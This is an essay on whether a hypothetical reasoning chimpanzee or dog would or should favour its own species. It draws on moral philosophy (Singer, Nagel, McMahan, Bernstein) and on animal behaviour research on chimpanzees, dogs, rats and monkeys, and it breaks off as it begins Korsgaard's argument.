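# Would a reasoning chimpanzee or dog favour its own kind? Species partiality and impartial ethics

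## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Species partiality is the practice of giving individuals extra weight because they belong to one's own species. Most people practise it. Nearly everyone would be baffled by a rescuer who carried a cat out of a burning building and left behind a person he could have saved as easily. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether this preference is justified or a prejudice. One way to approach the dispute is to imagine a member of another species making the choice. If humans may put humans first, a chimpanzee able to think about right and wrong might seem entitled to put chimpanzees first, unless humans have some feature that a chimpanzee would also have to respect.

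The reasoning chimpanzee has to be imaginary because, as Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Humans first*, a series of experiments on moral judgement, actual animals cannot reason about right and wrong. They note that a human therefore always makes the choice between a human and an animal. That makes it hard to tell whether the reasons for choosing the human hold for everyone or only for other humans.

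### Two cases

Suppose a chimpanzee can weigh reasons and still has the attachments that chimpanzees have. It holds one dose of medicine, and two strangers, a chimpanzee and a human, are in equal pain from the same illness. The dose would relieve either patient completely but cannot be divided. Now suppose a dog that can also weigh reasons holds the dose and has to choose between a dog it has never met and the human it lives with, who are equally sick.

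The philosopher Mark Bernstein uses a simpler version in his book *The Moral Equality of Humans and Animals* (2015). In Engel's account (*Bernstein on Moral Status and the Comparative Value of Lives*, 2017), a human and a dog feel exactly the same pain, and an ideally impartial agent has a single dose of painkiller. Pain is a better test here than death because a lifesaving dose would raise a further dispute about the value of lives. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) set off much of the modern debate, holds that equal pains are equally bad whoever feels them, but that how great a loss death is depends partly on how aware a being was of its own existence over time.

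Even with pain, we have to assume to some extent that the interests we are comparing are equal. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, doubts that the interests of different species are often similar enough to compare. He gives the example of the green sea turtle, a solitary animal that does not rear its young and so is unlikely to suffer from losing them as a human parent suffers from losing a child. It is easier to compare a human and a chimpanzee with the same illness, though we still have to assume that their interests are equal. The patients may also differ in intelligence, which someone might consider a reason to prefer the human. Where that matters, we can suppose that the chimpanzee is as intelligent as the human.

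A dog might favour a strange dog because they share a species, or its human because they are companions. If it treats its human, it is being partial, but its partiality has nothing to do with species.

### What the animal would do, may do and ought to do

Predicting whether the reasoning chimpanzee would treat the other chimpanzee rather than the human requires evidence about chimpanzees and about reasoning. Whether it may do so is a moral question about whether that choice would be wrong. Whether it ought to do so is a further moral question, because if it is merely permitted to favour its own kind, it does nothing wrong by treating the human instead.

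A confident prediction would settle neither of the moral questions. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, observes that partiality is widespread among animals and that evolution easily explains it. This explanation does not justify partiality, though Hooker also agrees with John Cottingham that partiality "certainly is not self-evidently" a flaw. Psychology does bear on duty in one respect. James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), argues from the maxim that ought implies can that nothing outside the motivational range of a normal human being can be a moral requirement, since norms "are cut to fit agents like us". On Griffin's argument, a reasoning chimpanzee would have no duty to treat a human while another chimpanzee suffered beside it if it were incapable of doing so. Merely finding the choice painful would not exempt it.

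The word "rationally" raises a similar problem. In the thinnest sense, an animal acts rationally when it does what best serves the desires it already has, so those desires alone determine whom it is rational to treat. A chimpanzee that cares most about chimpanzees is rational to treat the chimpanzee, while one that grew up among people and prefers them is rational to treat the human.

In a richer sense, acting rationally means responding to the reasons there are. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* attributes to T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and others the view that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act or attitude. On most views, the human's pain is such a fact even if the chimpanzee is indifferent to it. The dispute is over whether "this patient is a chimpanzee, like me" is another.

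Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, seems to have had something more demanding in mind. He thought it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view of the Universe", and added that "as a rational being" he was bound to aim at good generally. If he meant this literally (he may have meant only that he was morally bound), reason requires the same of every reasoner, chimpanzees included. Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good matters equally from that point of view, but questions whether we must therefore act on it, because each of us also has our own life to live. A reasoning chimpanzee could likewise grant that the human's pain matters just as much from that point of view, and still ask why it should choose from there. So two people who disagree about what reasoning would lead the animal to conclude may only be using the word "reasoning"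 in different senses.

### Three strengths of impartiality

To call someone impartial, one must specify among whom and in what respect. Bernard Gert holds that an agent is impartial toward a group in some respect when her actions in that respect don't depend on which members gain or lose by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children and impartial among the candidates while caring far more for her own children than for anyone else's. Similarly, a chimpanzee could be impartial among chimpanzees and still favour them over humans. The medicine case concerns its impartiality between chimpanzees and humans in relieving pain, and even that can be read in a weak, a middling or a strong sense.

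On the weak reading, the same rules hold for every agent. Philosophers call this universalizability, and in its minimal form it excludes little. A racist who thinks that one race's welfare matters more can satisfy it, as long as he holds that everyone ought to accept his view, including the people it disadvantages. A rule can also take into account who benefits. Hooker's example is the rule that you should spend your own time and money on friends and family before strangers when the benefits are about the same size. On his account, applying a rule impartially means using only the distinctions that the rule treats as relevant, and anyone can apply this rule that way.

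"Each may favour its own species" has the same form, and Robert Nozick relied on it when he extended the permission to lions. The principle passes the weak test. A human who claims the permission makes a real concession, because he must also grant it to the chimpanzee and accept that the chimpanzee may leave a human in pain. But the weak test does not rule out a man Hooker also describes, who backs a code of rules because it suits his own group and then applies it with complete fairness.

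The middle reading is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives like interests the same weight whoever has them. Equal weight can require different treatment. Singer writes in *All Animals Are Equal* that concern for children growing up in America would require teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than leaving them with other pigs where there is enough food and room to run.

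The permission "each may favour its own species" fails this test. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to a unit of relief for a member of its own species, when a unit for anyone else counts as 1. The agent treats the member of its own species whenever *w* times the benefit to that patient is greater than the benefit to the other patient. Equal consideration requires *w* to be 1, but a chimpanzee that uses the permission sets it higher.

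In the medicine case the two benefits are the same, so any *w* above 1 sends the dose to the chimpanzee. The case can therefore detect species partiality but not measure it. Measuring it would require unequal benefits, such as one hour of relief for the chimpanzee or ten for the human. James Rachels, an American ally of Singer's, drew a related distinction between mild and radical speciesism, which Fjellstrom (2002) examines in *Specifying Speciesism*. A mild speciesist favours their own species when the interests at stake are comparable, while a radical speciesist puts even trivial interests of their own species ahead of the vital interests of others. Hardly anyone defends unlimited partiality even within the family. Hooker, for example, thinks it would be wrong to give your mother one more minute of happy life when you could give a stranger a decade.

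If *w* is exactly 1, either choice in the medicine case does the same amount of good. In a parallel case, with one aspirin and two equally bad headaches, Engel advises drawing lots.

The strong reading keeps equal weight and adds that all of an agent's aims must be agent-neutral, meaning that anyone in a position to promote them has reason to share them. The standard example is act consequentialism, the theory that one must always do whatever produces the best outcome overall. William Godwin concluded in 1793 that if only one person can be saved from a fire, one should save Archbishop Fénelon, a benefactor of thousands, rather than a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid is one's own mother. Equal weight alone permits some aims that are not agent-neutral. Someone who refuses to commit one murder to prevent five need not think the one victim's life is worth more than the others. She objects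 to committing murder herself, and no purely agent-neutral theory can accept that objection.

In the debate over animals, equal weight is the sense of "impartiality" that matters most, and the word has that sense from here on unless qualified. A rule that lets people give unequal weight may still have an impartial defence. Many philosophers who think parents may favour their own children argue that a rule allowing this is acceptable from everyone's point of view, or does the most good when everyone follows it. The same defence might be tried for favouring one's species. If it worked, it would justify species partiality without making it impartial.

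### Moral agents, moral patients and speciesism

A moral agent is a being that can judge and act on moral reasons. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can make moral judgements. Babies are patients but not agents, and so are ordinary dogs if animals count morally at all. The chimpanzee with the medicine is both an agent and a patient, but the two strangers in front of it need only be patients.

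"Speciesism" is a more contentious word. The psychologist Richard Ryder introduced it in 1971, as Fjellstrom recounts, and Singer took it up. Fjellstrom wants to reserve it for opinions that lack intellectual warrant, as with "prejudice". The philosopher Oscar Horta likewise defines discrimination as unjustified, and he would call a vegan speciesist who harms no animals but gives only to human causes because "we should always help members of our species first". Hopster prefers to use the word descriptively, without implying that speciesism is wrong. His usage is better for asking whether favouring one's own species is wrong, because the other would settle the question by definition. Here, "speciesism" therefore means giving interests different weight because of species, whether or not that is wrong.

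The definition must also cover animals that choose. Fjellstrom confines the term to opinions that favour humans, so it would not apply to a chimpanzee that put chimpanzees first. Singer's original definition, a bias toward one's own species, would not apply to a chimpanzee that put humans first. *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe* (Singer 2023), a Polish extract from *Animal Liberation Now*, adds a secondary form, in which people care more about dogs than about pigs with similar interests. The neutral definition covers all three cases.

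### McMahan's Martian

Most of what follows depends on the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. On Nagel's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets it out, a reason is agent-relative if its general form includes an "essential reference to the person who has it", and agent-neutral otherwise. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If her happiness counts simply as somebody's happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and I would have just as much reason to call a stranger if that produced as much happiness. If it counts because she is my friend, the reason is agent-relative, and you, who have never met her, do not share it.

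Three principles for the medicine case have the same structure. In each, *p* is any agent and *A* is any act available to *p*.

- If *A* would relieve someone's pain, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- If *A* would relieve the pain of a member of *p*'s own species, *p* has an extra reason to do *A*.
- If *A* would relieve the pain of a human being, *p* has an extra reason to do *A*.

Only the principle about *p*'s own species mentions *p* in its condition, so only it is agent-relative. The principle about human beings is as agent-neutral as the plain principle about pain, but it gives species unequal weight. Agent-neutrality and equal weight are therefore independent, and an ethic can give everyone the same aims while still ranking one species above the rest.

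The two principles that favour humans are hard to tell apart on Earth, because everyone who follows either of them is human. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, separates them by introducing a Martian. He discusses humans with cognitive disabilities so severe that their mental capacities are no greater than an animal's, and two arguments for still treating them better than animals. The first is that they belong to a kind whose normal members can reason, and that belonging to such a kind confers a higher moral status. The second is that they are specially related to the rest of us, as members of a family are to one another.

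If the argument from status is sound, Martians who are moral agents must show these human beings the respect they owe to any person. If only the special relation applies, the Martians have no direct reason to treat these humans differently from animals, because Martians are not party to that relation. They would have at most an indirect reason, out of respect for the other humans who care about them, just as we have a reason to be careful with somebody else's pet.

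A bond among human beings gives the reasoning chimpanzee, like the Martian, no direct reason to give the dose to the human, but a higher human status would. Unlike the Martian, the chimpanzee shares a species with the other patient. If shared species creates reasons at all, it has a reason to favour the sick chimpanzee. It may still have an indirect reason to help the human, since there may be people who love him, but the sick chimpanzee may have companions too, and between two strangers those considerations could easily cancel out.

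### Species-relativism and species-absolutism

Caviola and colleagues, who put choices of this kind to survey participants, have names for the two positions. Species-relativism is the view that all individuals should prioritise their own species, because they have special duties to its members. A weaker version says only that they may. Species-absolutism is the view that one species, in practice ours, comes first for every agent, so that even a non-human should save a human before one of its own, and should do so when the human's mental capacities are equal or lower. (Hopster uses "species-relativism" for something else, the view that species differ in morally relevant ways. In his sense Singer is a species-relativist and an opponent of speciesism at once.)

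Engel quotes two claims from Bernstein. The first is that human interests deserve preference over the similar interests of animals from all impartial agents capable of giving it. The second is that they deserve it "from all and only (capable) fellow humans". Engel objects that interests cannot deserve anything, and that the real question is whether an agent is justified in treating one being worse than another. This seems right, but it doesn't affect the contrast between the two claims. The first is species-absolutism. The second falls short of species-relativism because it covers only what humans owe to humans. It implies that a chimpanzee has no duty to put humans first, but a general principle about species is needed to conclude that the chimpanzee may put its own kind first.

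Pure absolutism must also rest on species alone. Bernstein tests this with Ned, a lifelong friend who turns out to have grown from recovered Neanderthal DNA. Ned is as clever, talkative and decent as anyone. An absolutist about *Homo sapiens* would have to say that the chimpanzee should help any member of our species over Ned when both are in equal pain, which is hard to believe. An absolutist who replies that Ned's rationality is what counts is appealing to minds rather than species, and must then say the same of a sick chimpanzee with a mind as good as the human's.

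| View | The chimpanzee's dose | The dog's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Species-relativism as a duty | To the chimpanzee | To the strange dog, unless companionship outweighs species |
| Species-relativism as a permission | To the chimpanzee, if it likes | To the strange dog, if it likes |
| Species-absolutism in favour of humans | To the human | To the human |
| Equal weight for like interests | By lot | By lot |
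| No weight for species, extra weight for companions | By lot | To the human |

A dog that treats its human fits both absolutism and ordinary loyalty to a companion, so its choice is poor evidence for either. The chimpanzee's choice between strangers is better evidence because neither is its companion. It also makes anyone who thinks that humans come first choose between relativism and absolutism. The relativist has to accept that the chimpanzee may pass over the human, and the absolutist has to identify something about the human that gives a chimpanzee a reason to help.

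## What counts as a chimpanzee's or a dog's own kind

Studies of real chimpanzees and dogs give little support to the idea that either animal is attached to its species, and so does the theory of how helping evolves. Biologists have spent decades recording whom chimpanzees groom, feed and kill, and whose company calms a frightened dog. These records are relevant because the imagined reasoning animals are stipulated to have the attachments of real ones. Species-relativism gets much of its appeal from the assumption that a chimpanzee able to weigh reasons would start out on the side of chimpanzees, and a dog on the side of dogs.

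### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the English biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection can spread a trait that makes an animal help another at its own expense. The trait spreads if

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Biologists count the gains and losses in offspring. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring to help a full sibling raise three more. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5, so *rB* is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, and the trait spreads. For a random conspecific (a member of the same species) from the same population, *r* is close to 0. The same help then gives an *rB* of about 0, and it would still be about 0 if the recipient raised thirty more offspring.

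This looks wrong at first, since any two members of a species have nearly all their DNA in common. The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn pressed the objection: if conspecifics share more than 99 per cent of their genes, why has selection not made them all altruistic to one another? The answer is that *r* measures relatedness against the population average. Let *Q* be the probability that helper and recipient carry matching copies of a gene, and *Q̄* the average probability for pairs drawn at random from the population. Then

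*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

If random pairs match 99 per cent of the time and siblings 99.5 per cent, *r* for siblings is 0.005 divided by 0.01, or 0.5. For a random pair, *Q* equals *Q̄* and *r* is 0. The average matters because a gene variant can spread only if rival variants become rarer. If an animal helps all members of its species equally, it helps carriers of the rival variants as much as carriers of its own, and it loses some of its own reproduction by helping. Hamilton later pointed out that *r* is negative between individuals less related than average, so selection can in principle spread a trait for harming them.

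Kinship, then, gives a chimpanzee no more reason to help a strange chimpanzee than to help a human. It may have less reason to help the chimpanzee, because members of the same species are especially direct competitors. As the biologist Richard Dawkins observes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), they live in the same places and need the same food and mates. Dawkins is arguing against the once common belief that animals act for the good of the species. If the members of a population all make sacrifices for one another, an animal that accepts the sacrifices and makes none will leave more offspring than the rest. Its offspring will inherit its habits, and after enough generations the altruists will be gone. The population might be worse off, and might even die out sooner than a rival population, but Dawkins argues that groups die out too slowly to stop the process inside each of them.

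He also asks why anyone who believes in selection for the good of a group should stop at the species. By the same reasoning, lions might be expected to spare antelopes for the good of the mammals, since both are mammals. He concludes that speciesism has "no proper basis in evolutionary biology", but does not claim to know whether it has a better moral basis than racism.

Some biologists give selection between groups more weight than Dawkins does. Even if they are right, this selection would make animals loyal to their troop rather than their species, because it requires groups that compete, and a monkey troop's main competitors are other troops of the same species.

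Unrelated animals also help each other, and in 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers explained how this can evolve when the recipient is likely to return the help. One of his examples was the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish of other species, even though they could easily eat it. So selection can favour helping both relatives and partners who return the help. These are usually members of the helper's own species, but neither explanation depends on this.

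Animals have to judge relatedness by cues that usually accompany it, such as having grown up together, rather than by calculating *r*. An animal can therefore become attached to whoever happens to be there, related or not.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees live in communities that defend a territory against their neighbours, sometimes lethally. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest living relative. They counted 152 killings of chimpanzees by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 and suspected 53. Of the 99 victims in the observed and inferred cases, 62 (63 per cent) came from outside the killers' community.

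That share understates the danger of being an outsider. A chimpanzee could attack a member of its own community on any day, but at Kanyawara in Uganda, the chimpanzees that researchers followed met outsiders on only 1.9 per cent of days. In clashes between communities where the numbers on both sides were known, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one.

Some anthropologists had blamed the killing on human interference, such as feeding the animals or cutting down their forest. Wilson and colleagues found no sign of this. Killings were more frequent where there were more adult males and where chimpanzees lived at higher density, and the site with the highest rate, Ngogo in Uganda, was relatively undisturbed. Killing also seems to benefit the killers' community. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that females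 at Ngogo had more offspring, and more of their infants survived, after the community killed many of its neighbours and took over part of their land.

Chimpanzees also kill members of their own community, who made up 37 of the 99 victims. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes hostility to neighbours in every population studied, but consistently few killings at Taï in West Africa.

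A stranger case has since emerged at Ngogo, where the largest known chimpanzee community got on as one group for two decades. In 2015 researchers saw two clusters start to avoid each other, and by 2018 these were separate groups with their own territories, with 83 animals in the Western group and 107 in the Central group (UT Austin, *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, 2026). *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years, members of the smaller Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

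It is not clear why the community broke up. The male hierarchy changed at about the same time, and several adult males who may have held the clusters together had died the year before. But the attackers and the older victims had known one another for years. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, says that "new group identities are overriding cooperative relationships". Between 2014 and 2018 the victims stopped belonging to the same group as their attackers, though they were still the same species and had not become strangers.

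The one possible precedent is from Gombe in Tanzania, where a community appeared to split in the 1970s. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* recounts that males of one faction killed all six males and an adult female of the other within four years. Primatologists have argued about the case ever since, partly because researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees there, which nobody did at Ngogo.

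All this shows that sharing a species does not protect a chimpanzee from other chimpanzees, but it does not quite show that species counts for nothing with them. Chimpanzees compete for land and mates mostly with other chimpanzees, so most of their victims would be chimpanzees even if they mildly preferred their own species. They also attack other apes when they get the chance. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees heavily outnumbered a group of gorillas and killed infants, much as they do with neighbouring chimpanzees. Two incidents are too few to compare how often chimpanzees attack gorillas with how often they attack each other.

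A better test would keep the situation the same and vary only who is in it. *Chimpanzees Empathize with Group Mates and Humans* (2014), by the primatologists Matthew Campbell and Frans de Waal, reports an experiment close to this. They showed captive chimpanzees videos of various individuals yawning and counted how often the viewers yawned too. The chimpanzees caught yawns from members of their own group and about as readily from humans, including humans they had never met, but not from unfamiliar chimpanzees or gelada baboons. Campbell and de Waal treat contagious yawning as a sign of involuntary empathy, which other researchers dispute, and captive chimpanzees have had years of friendly dealings with people. Still, the experiment compares a strange chimpanzee with a strange human, as the medicine case does, and on this one modest measure the chimpanzees responded more to the human.

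Bonobos tolerate members of other groups and sometimes cooperate with them. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in the four bonobo communities they studied. *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) examines cooperation between groups, and Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* gives the figures. Two groups in the Congo met nearly 100 times in two years and spent a fifth of that time together. Members of different groups accounted for 10 per cent of more than 3,700 grooming bouts, 15 per cent of alliances against a third bonobo and 6 per cent of food sharing. Only 14 per cent of the bonobos that shared food with a partner in the other group got any back from that partner during the study. According to Surbeck, chimpanzees share food only within their own group.

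The bonobos were choosy about which outsiders they cooperated with, so this may not be the beginnings of loyalty to a species. Those that cooperated a lot within their own group sought out bonobos in the other group that did the same, and the outsiders they helped were ones they met repeatedly. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025) reports that when a bonobo formed an alliance with a member of its own group during these meetings, the target was usually an outsider, but that females also regularly joined females or males of the other group to attack males.

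The contrast between peaceful bonobos and violent chimpanzees also needs qualifying. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) compares captive groups and finds no overall difference in aggression between the species, but large differences between groups. Captive groups have no neighbours to fight, so this finding doesn't bear on the difference in how the two species treat outsiders. The variation between groups does make it harder to generalise about what chimpanzees are like.

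### Dogs

A dog's closest companion is often a human, so researchers can compare a dog's attachment to a human with its attachment to another dog. Tuber, Hennessy and colleagues (1996) did this in *Behavioral and Glucocorticoid Responses of Adult Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris)* by measuring glucocorticoids, hormones that rise under stress. Hennessy, Willen and Schiml (2020) recount in *Psychological Stress, Its Reduction, and Long-Term Consequences* that the dogs were seven to nine years old, had lived in pairs of littermates since they were about eight weeks old, and had had the same human caretaker all their lives. The experimenters put each dog in an unfamiliar place alone, with its kennel mate, or with the caretaker.

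Dogs on their own grew restless and their hormone levels rose. The levels rose just as much when the kennel mate was there, but not at all when the caretaker was. The dogs also stayed near the caretaker and sought attention more often than they did with the other dog. When the experimenters took one dog away from the home kennel for four hours, they found no measurable effect on the one left behind. The kennel mates were siblings, with a Hamilton's *r* of 0.5, and the caretaker was unrelated to them.

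Later work suggests that dogs mind losing each other more than this. Walker, Waran and Phillips (2014), in *The effect of conspecific removal on the behaviour and physiology*, separated shelter dogs that shared a kennel. The dogs' cortisol, the main glucocorticoid, did not change, but their behaviour got worse and an immune marker that can indicate stress rose from about 370 to 444 nanograms per millilitre. *Similar behavioral but different endocrine responses to conspecific interactions* cites another experiment in which dogs' stress hormones rose after a brief separation from their pack, though the dogs had also faced a strange object and other disturbances that could account for the rise. So dogs form bonds with each other, but a companion dog seems to calm a frightened dog less than a familiar person does.

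The caretaker also brought the food, which Clive Wynne, a psychologist who studies dogs, considers important. *The Indispensable Dog* (Wynne 2021) reviews evidence that dogs compete with each other more than wolves do. When researchers gave groups of each a carcass, low-ranking wolves ate about as much as high-ranking ones, while high-ranking dogs kept the carcass to themselves. When two animals had to pull strings at the same time to get a reward, wolves succeeded but none of the dogs did, although pet dogs in another study managed it after a lot of training. Wynne's explanation is that wolves have to hunt together, whereas dogs live on what people leave or give them and gain little from having another dog at the rubbish heap.

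He proposes that dogs treat people as extremely high-ranking companions, because people control everything a dog needs and happen to give some of the signals dogs use to recognise rank. If he is right, a dog can live with humans as it does without ever noticing that they are a different species, so its social life does not require the category "its own species".

But dogs can evidently tell dogs from humans. Bunford, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Brain Imaging Reveals Analogous and Divergent Patterns*, trained 20 family dogs to lie still in a brain scanner and showed them two-second videos of the faces and the backs of the heads of unfamiliar dogs and humans. Thirty people watched the same videos. For each small patch of brain that responded, the researchers compared the effect of the head's species with the effect of whether it faced the camera. Species made more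 difference in 94.6 per cent of this tissue in dogs, but in only 10.8 per cent in humans.

That 94.6 per cent does not show that dogs are naturally partial to dogs. When neuroscientists call it a "preference" for conspecifics, they mean a stronger response to the picture. A dog has many reasons to notice another dog, including the chance of a fight. If the response measured attachment, the figure for humans would imply that people care much less about their own species than dogs do. The scans show that the dog's visual system distinguishes dogs from humans. How the dog acts on that distinction depends on its history, and shepherds have known for centuries how to use this.

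Charles Darwin described the method after seeing sheepdogs at work in Uruguay in 1833. The shepherd took a puppy from its mother when it was very young, held a ewe for it to suckle three or four times a day, and made it a nest of wool in the sheep pen. He kept it away from other dogs and from the children of the family, and usually castrated it, so that it would grow up with hardly any "feelings in common with the rest of its kind". The grown dog stayed with the flock miles from any person. Darwin heard that packs of wild dogs almost never attacked a flock guarded by even one such dog. From the late 1970s, the American biologists Ray and Lorna Coppinger used the same principle with guarding dogs they placed with farmers across the United States. They raised the pups among sheep during the first few months, when dogs form social bonds most easily.

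It is hard to know what such a dog feels about sheep, and some of its apparent devotion may be habit or attachment to a place. But it chooses to live with sheep and barks at dogs that come near them because a shepherd controlled its company for a few months as a puppy. If the shepherd had put the same puppy in a house, it would have become attached to the family.

### How rats and monkeys choose whom to help

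Dogs might be a special case, unlike rats, because they have lived with people for over 15,000 years. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that separates familiarity from type more cleanly than any of the work on dogs. The researchers put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube whose door only the free rat could open. They repeated this for an hour a day over 12 days and recorded which rats learned to open the door. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawleys, and the trapped rat was either another Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, a strain with black and white fur.

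| Free rat's history | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with own strain | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with own strain | Stranger of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with own strain | Stranger of other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Living with one rat of other strain | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived for two weeks with one rat of other strain | Stranger of other strain | 8 of 12 |
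| Raised from birth by other strain | Stranger of other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Raised from birth by other strain | Stranger of own strain | 1 of 8 |

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats' preference for helping their own strain is not inborn. Among ordinary rats, ten of 12 freed a stranger of their own strain and four of 16 freed a stranger of the other. But Sprague-Dawley rats fostered among Long-Evans rats helped Long-Evans strangers and ignored their own strain. The one exception was the only fostered rat that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened.

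The groups were small. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, so fear may have kept some of them from opening the door, though it would not explain why they opened it for one strain and not the other. A rat might also open the door because it wants company, without any concern for the trapped rat. Both strains belong to one species, so the experiment does not show how a rat raised by mice would treat a trapped mouse.

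Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat was enough to make most of the rats help Long-Evans rats they had never met. So they had a notion of kind, in some limited sense, but they had learned it from the rats they lived with. If dogs are similar, a dog raised by people might be partial to humans in general, including strangers. Age may matter too. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024), a review of such experiments, mentions one in which adolescent rats freed trapped rats regardless of group and only adults discriminated.

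In the best-known experiment on animals giving something up for one another, published in 1964, Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris taught 15 hungry rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling chains. They then wired the chain that delivered more food so that pulling it also gave an electric shock to another monkey in plain view. Ten monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it gave only half as much food. Of the remaining five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for 12, going without food the whole time. Monkeys were more likely to hold back if they had once been shocked themselves or had shared a cage with the other monkey. Rank, size and sex made no significant difference.

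Philosophers often cite these monkeys as evidence of something like conscience in animals. The experiment cannot show whether they favoured their own species, however, because every animal that received a shock was a rhesus monkey. A subject that went hungry may have been responding to a fellow rhesus. It may equally have been responding to any animal thrashing in pain, and would have done the same for a dog. Or it may just have found the sight and noise unpleasant and wanted them to stop. To detect species partiality, the experimenters would have needed victims of at least two species, both equally familiar to the subjects. Familiarity matters because the monkeys treated cagemates better than other monkeys, so at least part of their restraint depended on knowing the victim.

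### Where a species ends

Another difficulty with supposing that an animal's loyalties follow its species is that species do not have sharp boundaries. On the most familiar definition, a species is a set of populations whose members can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. This works well for chimpanzees and humans, but not for the *Ensatina* salamanders of California, which live in a ring around the Central Valley. Each population interbreeds with the next, but where the ends of the ring meet in the south, the two forms live side by side and hardly ever interbreed. They are one species if neighbouring populations always belong to the same species, but two if judged by whether they interbreed with each other. The herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull were the textbook example of such a ring until genetic work in 2004 suggested that they do not form one.

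Dawkins argues in *Gaps in the Mind* (1993) that every pair of related species was once connected like this, with the intermediates spread through time rather than around a valley like the salamanders. He imagines a woman on the coast of East Africa holding her mother's hand, her mother holding the grandmother's, and so on inland. If each generation takes up a yard, the line reaches the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees in under 300 miles. A second line, starting with another daughter of that ancestor, runs back to the coast and ends with a living chimpanzee. No mother in either line belongs to a different species from her daughter, and we can tell humans from chimpanzees so easily because all the intermediates are dead.

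The distinction is still real, just as noon is still day even though day shades into night. In the medicine case, nobody doubts which patient is the chimpanzee. But to apply the principle that each may favour its own species, we have to know who belongs to that species, and we would have no clear answer if some of the intermediates had survived.

There is currently no clear answer for dogs. The title of the kennel study calls the dog *Canis familiaris*, a species of its own, while Wynne calls it *Canis lupus familiaris*, which makes it a kind of wolf. A sheepdog that drives off a wolf is siding with sheep against a member of its own species only under Wynne's classification, but the choice of classification doesn't change the dog's loyalties.

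A wild chimpanzee is loyal to the current members of its community, especially its relatives and allies. A dog is loyal to those it grew up with and those it lives with, whether they are people, dogs or sheep. These facts don't show whom the animal would be justified in favouring, but they affect what we should expect it to do in the two medicine cases. The dog's attachments would lead it to treat its human. The chimpanzee's attachments would give it no particular wish to save a strange chimpanzee, which in the wild it would be more likely to fear or attack. If it gave the stranger the dose because both were chimpanzees, it would be acting on an idea that no actual chimpanzee seems to have and that it would have had to reach by reasoning.

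## From what is good for a species to what its members ought to do

A chimpanzee with no natural loyalty to its species might still try to reason its way to one. It could start from the idea that nothing is simply good, since some things are good for chimpanzees and others for dogs or humans. Perhaps, then, a chimpanzee need only concern itself with what is good for chimpanzees. Aristotle takes a similar first step in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that what is healthy or good differs for human beings and for fish, while what is white or straight is always the same. He adds that no single wisdom covers the good of all animals, just as no single art of medicine covers everything that exists.

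### "Good for a dog" and "good, according to dogs"

Chocolate is harmless to most people but poisonous to dogs. A person can know that it is bad for dogs, even though a dog that has tasted it would probably rate it highly. So what is good for a dog, in the sense of benefiting it, can differ from what dogs judge to be good.

Aristotle's remark is about what benefits each species. It implies that helping a stranded fish means putting it back in the water, while helping a drowning swimmer means pulling them out, but by itself it gives no reason to think that only fish should care about fish. Similarly, a vet who treats dogs, parrots and tortoises has to know what is good for each species, but none of those facts entitles her to neglect an animal because it isn't human.

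To conclude that it should be loyal to its species, the chimpanzee needs a notion of good closer to "good according to chimpanzees" than to "good for chimpanzees". It would have to hold that a human's pain is bad by human standards but does not count by chimpanzee standards, and that no further standard applies to both. Differences in what benefits each species do not establish this, because it is a claim about whose judgement settles what is good.

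### Korsgaard on importance

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, does think that all value depends on creatures. She argues in her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that value is "tethered" to the creatures for whom things are good or bad. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, sets out the argument at more length. It runs roughly as follows:

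1. Whatever is good is good for some creature, and whatever is important is important to some creature.
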